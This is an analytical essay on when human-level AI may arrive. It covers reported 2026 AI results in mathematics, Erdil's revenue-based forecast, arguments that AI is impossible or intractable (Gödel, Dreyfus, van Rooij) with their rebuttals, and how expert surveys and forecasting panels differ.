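In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have since verified the proof independently, and thinks it may be the most important advance in mathematics in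 a century. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution needs insight and can't be scheduled.

A result from October is perhaps the best evidence of AI originality. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method would need at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst cases, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic also published a method that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and said that Claude had found the core of it without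 human input.

Researchers had relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, so the models can't have reached their answer by repeating what the literature assumed. It is harder to judge how much people contributed to the other results. A person worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

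These results show that AI can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In the same month, models solved a Millennium Prize problem and almost all of FrontierMath, a set of hard problems with known answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems like FrontierMath's and producing new insights.

They don't show that AI can do the same where nobody can check the answer by machine. A proof in a formal language such as Lean consists of steps that a small program can verify one by one. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the attempts are independent, 50,000 of them will include at least one success with probability

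$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

and the checker will find it. Now suppose the attempts are business plans, and the best available judge wrongly approves 1% of bad ones. The same 50,000 attempts contain about five good plans, and the judge approves them along with 500 bad ones. More attempts produce more of both, so extra computing can't make up for a poor judge.

People had also posed all three problems in advance, and choosing a good question is a different skill. Narayanan's team is testing something closer to that skill by giving agents a few thousand dollars and an open-ended machine-learning problem that a human team has studied for months without yet publishing its work. The human team then judges what the agents produce. If the agents do well, the case that creativity needs a new discovery will be weaker outside mathematics too.

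### Erdil's case for several decades

A forecaster can expect human-level AI to take a long time without believing that anything fundamental is missing. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance within ten. His median for a very similar milestone had been 40 years in the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*.

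Erdil estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do from home, and assumes that AI would have automated all of it once AI revenue reached that amount. He measures AI's progress by Nvidia's revenue, which was about $150 billion a year when he made the estimate. It would have to double about seven times to reach $20 trillion, which would take seven years at one doubling a year. But very fast growth usually slows. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, then at most twice more in the next 25 years, after adjusting for inflation.

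Erdil's preferred forecast has the growth rate fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate falls by a fraction $s$ each time, seven doublings take

$$t = \sum_{k=0}^{6} \frac{1}{(1-s)^k}$$

years.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 15% | 12 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% | 127 years |

Erdil says that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a forecast of several decades, but in the table a 15% fall gives 12 years. His threshold may also be too high. If competition pushed the price of AI's work down to a tenth of human wages, AI could do all of that work for $2 trillion a year, a level reached more than three doublings sooner.

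AI revenue growth has not slowed so far. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the whole industry's revenue was in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. Sixteen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion. That growth is faster than he expected, but internet companies also grew quickly for ten years before their growth collapsed.

His other main argument is that AI will probably need at least as much computing as the brains of the workers it replaces. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks evolution made easy for people, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines. Erdil infers that AI's advantage will shrink as it takes on more human tasks. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that agents did in 2025.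 At $10^{15}$ operations per second for each brain, all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about 4 million brains. Erdil calculates that $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the computing power of all human brains on Earth combined by about 2045.

But only a fraction of people could work from home, and they work about a quarter of the hours in a week. If there are a billion of them, replacing their work takes about a thirtieth of the computing in everyone's brains, and AI would reach that level five doublings before it matched the total.

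More importantly, both calculations are about replacing the whole remote workforce. AI Impacts counts automation as feasible once a laboratory could build a system that does the work, even if the world has only enough chips to run a few million copies. In separate arguments about ability, Erdil says he thinks an AI researcher's job is nearly as hard to automate as other remote work, and that a shortage of computing and real-world data would hold back automated research. He gave only a 10% chance that algorithms would start improving ten times as fast within a decade without much more computing. METR found that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which is well short of a tenfold increase. Erdil expects the economic effects later still, with a median of 2055 to 2060 for American growth above 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

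### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but their argument is mainly about its use. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new methods, product development and adoption, each of which has its own speed limits. The talk adds a last stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric one but kept the old belts and gears. They took 40 years to work out that small motors let them rearrange the whole factory.

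Software companies may be in a similar position. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and answering for it. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job goes only

$$\frac{1}{2/3 + 1/30} \approx 1.4$$

times as fast.

A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. The guide also disputes the evidence that people are adopting AI unusually fast. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users quickly but apparently needed another year to gain the next 100 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day.

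Most of this could be true in a world that already had human-level AI. Narayanan even says existing models are enough to transform the economy eventually, once people deal with obstacles such as regulation and knowledge that professionals have never written down. He also thinks AI's abilities are still a very long way from humanlike, mainly because of creativity, but he calls his explanations for this hypotheses that need testing.

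The comparison with electricity also weakens as AI approaches human level. An electric motor couldn't study a factory and suggest a better layout, but a machine that matched people at every task could. It could also take over the deciding and delivering as well as the coding. It would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, and for changes in the law. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Williams, who is sympathetic to them, thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on how fast and how far AI will change the world, but not on the direction of the change.

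### Is there an agreed list of what remains?

Levin and Maas's first sign of readiness is a list of known sub-problems whose solutions would together achieve the goal. Every ability discussed here has researchers and funding.

| Ability | Lines of attack | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Test-time training, better notes, frequent retraining | None agreed |
| Learning from a few examples | Reasoning models, new learning methods | Puzzles such as Chollet's |
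| Physical world | World models, robot data, simulation | Success on particular tasks |
| Reliability | Longer training tasks, agents that check each other | Narayanan and Kapoor's measures |
| Original ideas | Proof search, automated research | Open problems solved, in mathematics only |

But researchers don't agree that the list is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they kept finding more fundamental problems than they had realised. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has written about machines much more capable than people, a higher standard than human-level AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he wrote that we are "many, many key technical innovations away" from such machines, if they are possible at all.

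Lists of what AI can't do also have a poor record as forecasts. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers who assumed in 2013 that computers could take over a job only if programmers planned for every contingency. Neural networks that learned from unlabelled text removed that requirement. According to the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, summarised in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), few people five years ago predicted where AI would be today. The report also says that scaling is running into limits on data and computing, so developers are putting more effort into reasoning.

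The gaps may not be separate problems. If Sutskever is right that poor generalisation is the main weakness, a model that learned efficiently would probably also learn on the job and need less robot data. Suppose each of the five gaps has an 80% chance of being closed within ten years. The chance of closing them all is 80% if they share one cause, but $0.8^5$, or 33%, if they are independent. Researchers who agreed about every individual problem could therefore still disagree about whether human-level AI was likely within a decade.

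## Is there a good argument that it will take centuries or never happen?

Some critics think no amount of research will close these gaps, either because computers can't do what human minds do or because building a computer that can would take impossibly long. The usual reply is that people think with their brains, which are physical systems, so unless thinking needs something beyond physics, a machine that thinks must be possible too.

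The argument from the brain's existence is strong, but its conclusion is modest. It doesn't show what human-level AI would cost or when it could be built, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first neurons to us. It also doesn't show that a digital computer is enough. That requires the further premise that a computer can simulate any physical process, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that satisfying it in the strict sense requires a quantum computer rather than an ordinary one. Most neuroscientists doubt that thinking depends on delicate quantum effects, but the brain's existence alone doesn't prove them right.

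### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. For such a system $F$, he constructed a statement $G$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this statement". If $F$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, so $G$ is true. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used this to argue that human insight is not computation:

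1. Suppose some program $F$ can prove exactly what human mathematicians can prove.
2. $F$ cannot prove its own Gödel statement $G$.
3. Mathematicians can see that $G$ is true.
4. Mathematicians can therefore do something $F$ can't, so no such program exists.

The weak point is the claim that mathematicians can see that $G$ is true. Gödel showed only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and $F$ can prove that conditional statement itself. To assert $G$ without the condition, mathematicians would have to know that a complete description of their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among those who objected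 to assuming that people are infallible.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" (quoted in the essay *Paradigms for computation*). The brain could still run a procedure that sometimes goes wrong, or one that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, but correcting the errors they find doesn't show that none remain.

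Penrose suspects that the brain uses physics no ordinary computer can reproduce. Even if he is right, engineers might build a machine that uses the same physics. Gödel's theorem also hasn't stopped computers from doing the mathematics people care about. In 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and wrote some of the proofs in Lean, a formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies.

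### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers work by applying explicit rules to explicit facts, while human skill depends on know-how that people acquire through their bodies and can't fully put into rules. A driver who learns to stop at red lights also has to know what to do when a police officer waves the traffic through. A rule for that case would need its own exceptions, and so on without end.

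Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from rules, and both DARPA's self-driving vehicle and Cyc ran into the difficulty he described. But a neural network learns from examples instead of rules written by people, which is closer to Dreyfus's own account of how people acquire skills.

In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, acknowledged this difference but argued that a network would still need human-like needs and a human-like body to generalise from experience as people do. Language models, which have no bodies, have tested this claim. In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that no program could translate "the box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. Dreyfus's argument still has some force for manual work, where robots lag behind, so it gives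 a reason to expect HLMI later than AI that can do desk work, but it doesn't show that either is impossible.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that brains are physical systems. They deny that anyone can reproduce what brains do on a computer:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living person in a changing environment.
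3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce human intelligence.

They support the third premise with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so a long enough record is a good guide to the future. Many processes aren't like this. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, so each round multiplies that player's wealth by about

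$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

Training reduces a model's errors on past examples. Learning theory guarantees similar results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations that don't. They are right that there is no guarantee. But people also learn from the past, and they are intelligent without any guarantee that they will cope with new situations, so intelligence doesn't require one.

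The argument also assumes that a program must model whatever it has to match. A chess program beats the world champion without modelling how the champion thinks, and a program could likewise do people's work without being a mathematical model of a person.

Landgrebe and Smith reject the argument from the brain. They say a simulation would need the starting state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle, but brain emulation would work only if much less detail is enough. They also object that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain, and wouldn't predict an open environment. But a person also lives only one history and can't predict the world, so a simulation that did as well as a person would be human-level AI.

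They also dismiss the evidence from benchmarks, partly because models may have seen the answers in training. In February 2026 OpenAI reported flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems it audited from one popular test. However, some of these rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Leaked answers also can't explain how AI solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before.

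### A proof that learning is intractable

The most precise argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be computation and that human-level AI is possible in principle, but claim to prove that nobody can build it in practice by training a system on data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation, written as a string of $n$ binary digits, with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has every advantage. The data contain no errors, any learning method is allowed, including those nobody has invented yet, and a program that behaves like a person is certain to exist. Given a limit $K$ on the program's length, Ingenia has to find a program that responds as a person might with probability

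$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

where the situations come from the same distribution as the samples, and $c$ is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by luck. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, $c$ is 1%, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, either.

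The theorem is that no method can do this for every distribution in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$ steps. The proof uses a result from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). In Hirahara's problem, a computer gets random strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some program of length at most $k$ predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

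Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give the method Hirahara's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", setting $K = k$, then run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh strings. If the best program beat chance, a short program that predicts every label must exist. If none did, such a program almost certainly doesn't exist. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, and with it every problem in NP. So if NP problems have no fast solution, Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

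Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human until someone tests them rigorously.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on the assumption that computers can't solve every NP problem in polynomial time, even if they are allowed to use random numbers and make occasional errors ($\mathrm{NP} \not\subseteq \mathrm{BPP}$). This is slightly stronger than $\mathrm{P} \ne \mathrm{NP}$, and Guerzhoy (2026) describes both as widely believed but unproven in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*.

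AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't affect this assumption. The new method solves 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, which can still grow faster than any polynomial. For example, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is less than exponential, but at $n = 10{,}000$ it is about $10^{30}$. Hirahara's theorem doesn't rely on the hypothesis, though he mentions a related result that did.

The refutation removes one reason for thinking that learning would take an astronomical amount of computation. NP-hardness and the assumption about BPP together imply only that the time grows faster than every polynomial. The function $n^{\log_2\log_2 n}$ also grows faster than every polynomial, but at $n = 1{,}000$ it is about 9 billion steps, which a computer can do in a few seconds. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on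 AI's limits, since modern ciphers rely on hard problems. But we can't get a date from a theorem about growth without figures for problems of a particular size.

### People are not arbitrary

The main objection comes from *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). The samples in the story about Ingenia come from human behaviour, but the proof allows them to come from any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The theorem therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not necessarily on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

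Guerzhoy shows that the proof fails by applying it to a different task. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout, the mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that computers can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. But AlexNet did this well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

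Van Rooij and colleagues mistakenly treat the worst case as the case at hand. Timetabling is NP-hard in general, but a school with three teachers and plenty of rooms can write its timetable in an afternoon. To show that human behaviour is a hard case, they would need a mathematical description of it, which nobody has.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a related reason not to require so much of a learner. Every learning method does equally well when averaged equally over all possible tasks, so a method can be good at some tasks only by being bad at others. People can't learn from arbitrary distributions either; nobody could work out a good cipher from examples of its output. We don't consider humans less intelligent because of that.

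Hirahara's paper points to a further weakness. In his hard cases, if a short program exists, it simply checks whether an odd number of certain digits are 1. A computer can quickly find a function that fits the labels, much as schoolchildren solve simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a shorter program would do. With strings of 1,000 digits, listing which digits count takes only 1,000 bits, so a learner with slightly more memory could handle these cases easily. AI developers don't need the shortest possible program, although other problems, such as ciphers, are probably hard even for learners with plenty of memory.

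Guerzhoy considers whether the argument might be repaired by pointing out that people can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so human behaviour may include some of the unlearnable cases. But learning may become much easier if the data include the written working, and without it the task is no longer a natural one. Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that learning human behaviour is feasible, and the theorem does not settle the question.

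In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P equals NP. This is a good reason to doubt claims that every method is intractable. It is weaker against the claim that learning from samples of behaviour is intractable, because evolution didn't work that way and may have used far more computation than any company can afford.

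### Possible but centuries away

People can accept that human-level AI is possible and still expect it to take centuries, but confidence in such a late date requires evidence that earlier dates are unlikely. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that the field lacks a theory of general intelligence and that more data won't supply one. This supports part of the case for a late date, but researchers could find the missing theory next year or in 2300. McCarthy also thought that ideas were missing, and his range began at five years.

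A large enough compute requirement would be evidence of this kind. The largest of Cotra's anchors, a rerun of evolution, requires $10^{41}$ operations, about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ times as many as xAI used to train Grok 3. The table shows how long it would take to reach that figure without better algorithms.

| Growth of the largest training run | Time to reach $10^{41}$ operations |
|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, the recent rate | 24 years |
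| Doubling every 2.5 years | 120 years |
| 10% a year | 350 years |

Training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for 24 years, because no company could pay for it. But human-level AI would take several centuries only if training needed about $10^{41}$ operations, the highest estimate, and if compute grew very slowly and algorithms didn't improve. Nobody has shown that training needs anywhere near that many operations.

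Another possible argument is that some problems stay unsolved for centuries, and human-level AI may be one of them. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that turns this into a number. If all we know is that something has lasted $T$ years, and we assume that we are seeing it at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least $t$ more years is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

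Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for about 70 years, since the Dartmouth conference of 1956. A rule that estimates the remaining wait only from the time already spent gives a 12.5% chance of success within the next ten years, a median of 2096 and a 26% chance of waiting more than another two centuries. So even a forecaster who ignored everything we know about AI should think it more likely than not that the wait will be shorter than two centuries.

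The rule also did badly on famous problems in 2026. At the start of 2025, the Riemann hypothesis was 165 years old, and the rule gave it about a 1% chance of being solved within two years. It was solved in November 2026. One surprise might be luck, and it is easy to choose examples after they have been solved. But the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved only one in the next 25 years. Two more, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, were then solved within three months, both with AI doing much of the work.

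A problem's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will take when the amount of work on it suddenly increases. OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, or 880,000 agent-hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, but a task that needs centuries of work can now take less time because many agents can work on it at once.

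Some work can't be sped up this way. If human-level AI required ten experiments of 20 years each, and each depended on the result of the last, it would take two centuries no matter how many agents helped. Nobody has identified such a chain. War could also end the research, or governments could ban it and keep the ban in force. These seem better reasons than the impossibility arguments to think human-level AI might never arrive, but we can't use theorems about computers to estimate how likely they are, because they depend on what people do.

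## Why do surveys and forecasting panels still differ by decades?

Even people who think human-level AI is coming give very different dates. In the main surveys and forecasting panels of the past decade, the group medians range from about 2030 to 2164.

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016 and 2022. The figure for Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, comes from Sarma and colleagues. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the other panels.

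| Asked | Respondents | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | 2061 |
| | | FAOL | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | FAOL | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | 2047 |
| | | FAOL | 2116 |
| 2025 | 421 people, most early in their careers (Epoch AI) | HLMI | About 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus users | AGI by the site's own test, which is easier than many definitions | About 2033 |
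| April–May 2026 | Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters (same panel) | Same | 2047 |

Definitions explain some of these differences, but not all. The Forecasting Research Institute left out physical work, asked its panel two and a half years after AI Impacts ran its survey, and told the panel to assume that the milestone comes this century. All three should make its dates earlier than AI Impacts' 2047 for HLMI, but they are the same or slightly later. The requirement that AI beat 90th-percentile professionals may have made them later.

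Assuming the milestone will be reached this century also leaves out any doubt that it will. If an expert gives the milestone an 80% chance by 2100, a median of 2050 under that assumption means only a 40% chance by 2050.

### How three answers become a date

AI Impacts collects three points from each person, fits a gamma curve to them and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much these steps matter.

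Respondents who named years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. For respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random, so the difference comes from the format, not who answered. After curve fitting and averaging, the 50% point is 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate and gives them equal weight.

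The fitted curve matters most for the distant future. People who gave probabilities for FAOL considered 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. A gamma curve that fits these answers closely is

$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{94}\right)e^{-t/94}$$

where $t$ is in years. It gives 0.5%, 2% and 10% at the three dates and reaches 50% after 158 years, in 2181. AI Impacts hadn't asked these people about any year after 2073, so the date of 2181 comes from the shape of the curve. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves and found that the group's dates hardly changed, but any curve has to guess what people think about years they didn't consider.

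The choice of average makes more difference. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year, which is barely affected by how confident the sceptics are. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead, the mean is still 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0% respectively, but that method breaks down when anyone's curve is at 0% or 100%, as many curves in this survey are.

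Adamczewski used the median probability for each year, but reported very low confidence that this was an improvement. The median avoids a problem with the mean, which can fall where few respondents' opinions are. This happens for FAOL by 2100, because many respondents give a probability close to 0% and many others give one close to 100%. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents think full automation will probably never come.

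### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

The 69-year gap in 2023 between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from a single survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Since jobs are made up of tasks, a consistent forecaster would expect FAOL no later than HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so chance in one sample doesn't explain it.

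In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list possible reasons why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only the respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group first had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a particular difficult job may have pushed their dates later. The word "occupations" in the FAOL question may also suggest physical work more strongly than "tasks" in the HLMI question does.

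Some people may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only whether anyone could build them. Sarma and colleagues' review makes the same mistake.

The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated give little support to the explanation based on physical work. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. But the respondents were AI researchers, and some may have found it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job.

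AI Impacts also asked people in the survey how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This calculation ignores any acceleration, and HLMI requires more than one area to reach human level.

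Most researchers don't seem to have a settled date in mind before they see the question, so a gap of a few decades between two surveys with different wording is weak evidence that the respondents disagree. Adamczewski also found that people have reported the earlier HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date. Combining both questions and using medians, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

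People can also disagree about how a survey's results are reported. The forum post *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* described the Forecasting Research Institute's results on three scenarios for 2030. According to the post, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. A commenter who had looked at the relevant parts of the institute's report disagreed with this summary and saw "a very realistic chance" of significant misreporting.

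Even careful readers can easily misread scenario questions. AI might outcompete every software engineer by 2030 without curing any cancers, and respondents would then have to decide which scenario is closest. So the 23% is a poor estimate of the chance of any one achievement in the scenario. The dispute doesn't affect the panel's medians of 2047 and 2050, which come from a different question.

### How quickly answers go out of date

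The median forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts invited authors from four more publication venues in 2023, but their opinions were similar to those of the other respondents, so the change was probably real.

The respondents' general impression of AI apparently changed much more than their view of any given task. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, and the median dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. So the respondents don't seem to have worked out the new date from what AI still had to learn.

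Metaculus forecasts have moved further, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Users can change a forecast whenever they like, while a survey records only what people thought on the day they answered. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on such platforms often change quickly in response to major new models.

A newer survey isn't always a better one. Researchers surveyed in October 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Those surveyed in December 2024 still said about 30, less than two years before AI did it. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring, before that autumn's proofs and before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

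### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues, offered them payment, and told them only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% took part, compared with 4% in a similar survey by another team. AI Impacts also checked who had not replied, and found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

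These checks show that the survey represents AI researchers fairly well, but not that AI researchers are good at this kind of forecast. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats the dates as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

Forecasting platforms attract people who like forecasting and technology, and on real-money markets, someone with a stake in an AI company may try to move the price. The median date for HLMI from Epoch AI's mostly early-career group was about 17 years earlier than the median from AI Impacts' researchers, who had answered about two years before. New evidence could account for some of the difference, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had even newer evidence and gave much later dates, so the choice of respondents must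 matter a good deal.

Averages also hide how much people within one group disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Yet only 10% of the people AI Impacts asked said their view of when HLMI would arrive differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

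### People who work at AI companies

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but very different expectations for 2030.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
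| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| Say a task that suits AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The groups' answers about their own work aren't directly comparable, because many of Anthropic's staff write software, which AI does especially well. But the groups still differ by 52 percentage points on the question about a Nobel-level discovery, which is the same event for everyone.

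Sacher and colleagues think staff and the public differ because of their experience of AI, not because they have different theories about the economy. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. When the researchers put each group's answers into Anthropic's economic model, median US GDP growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap.

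AI company staff may expect faster progress than the public does because they use AI more and see new models early. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees have financial reasons to hope they are right. The survey can't separate these causes. A company could test whether it attracts people who already expect fast progress by asking new employees for their expectations on their first day and again a year later. If their expectations rose much faster than the public's over that year, experience would be a better explanation than who chooses to join.

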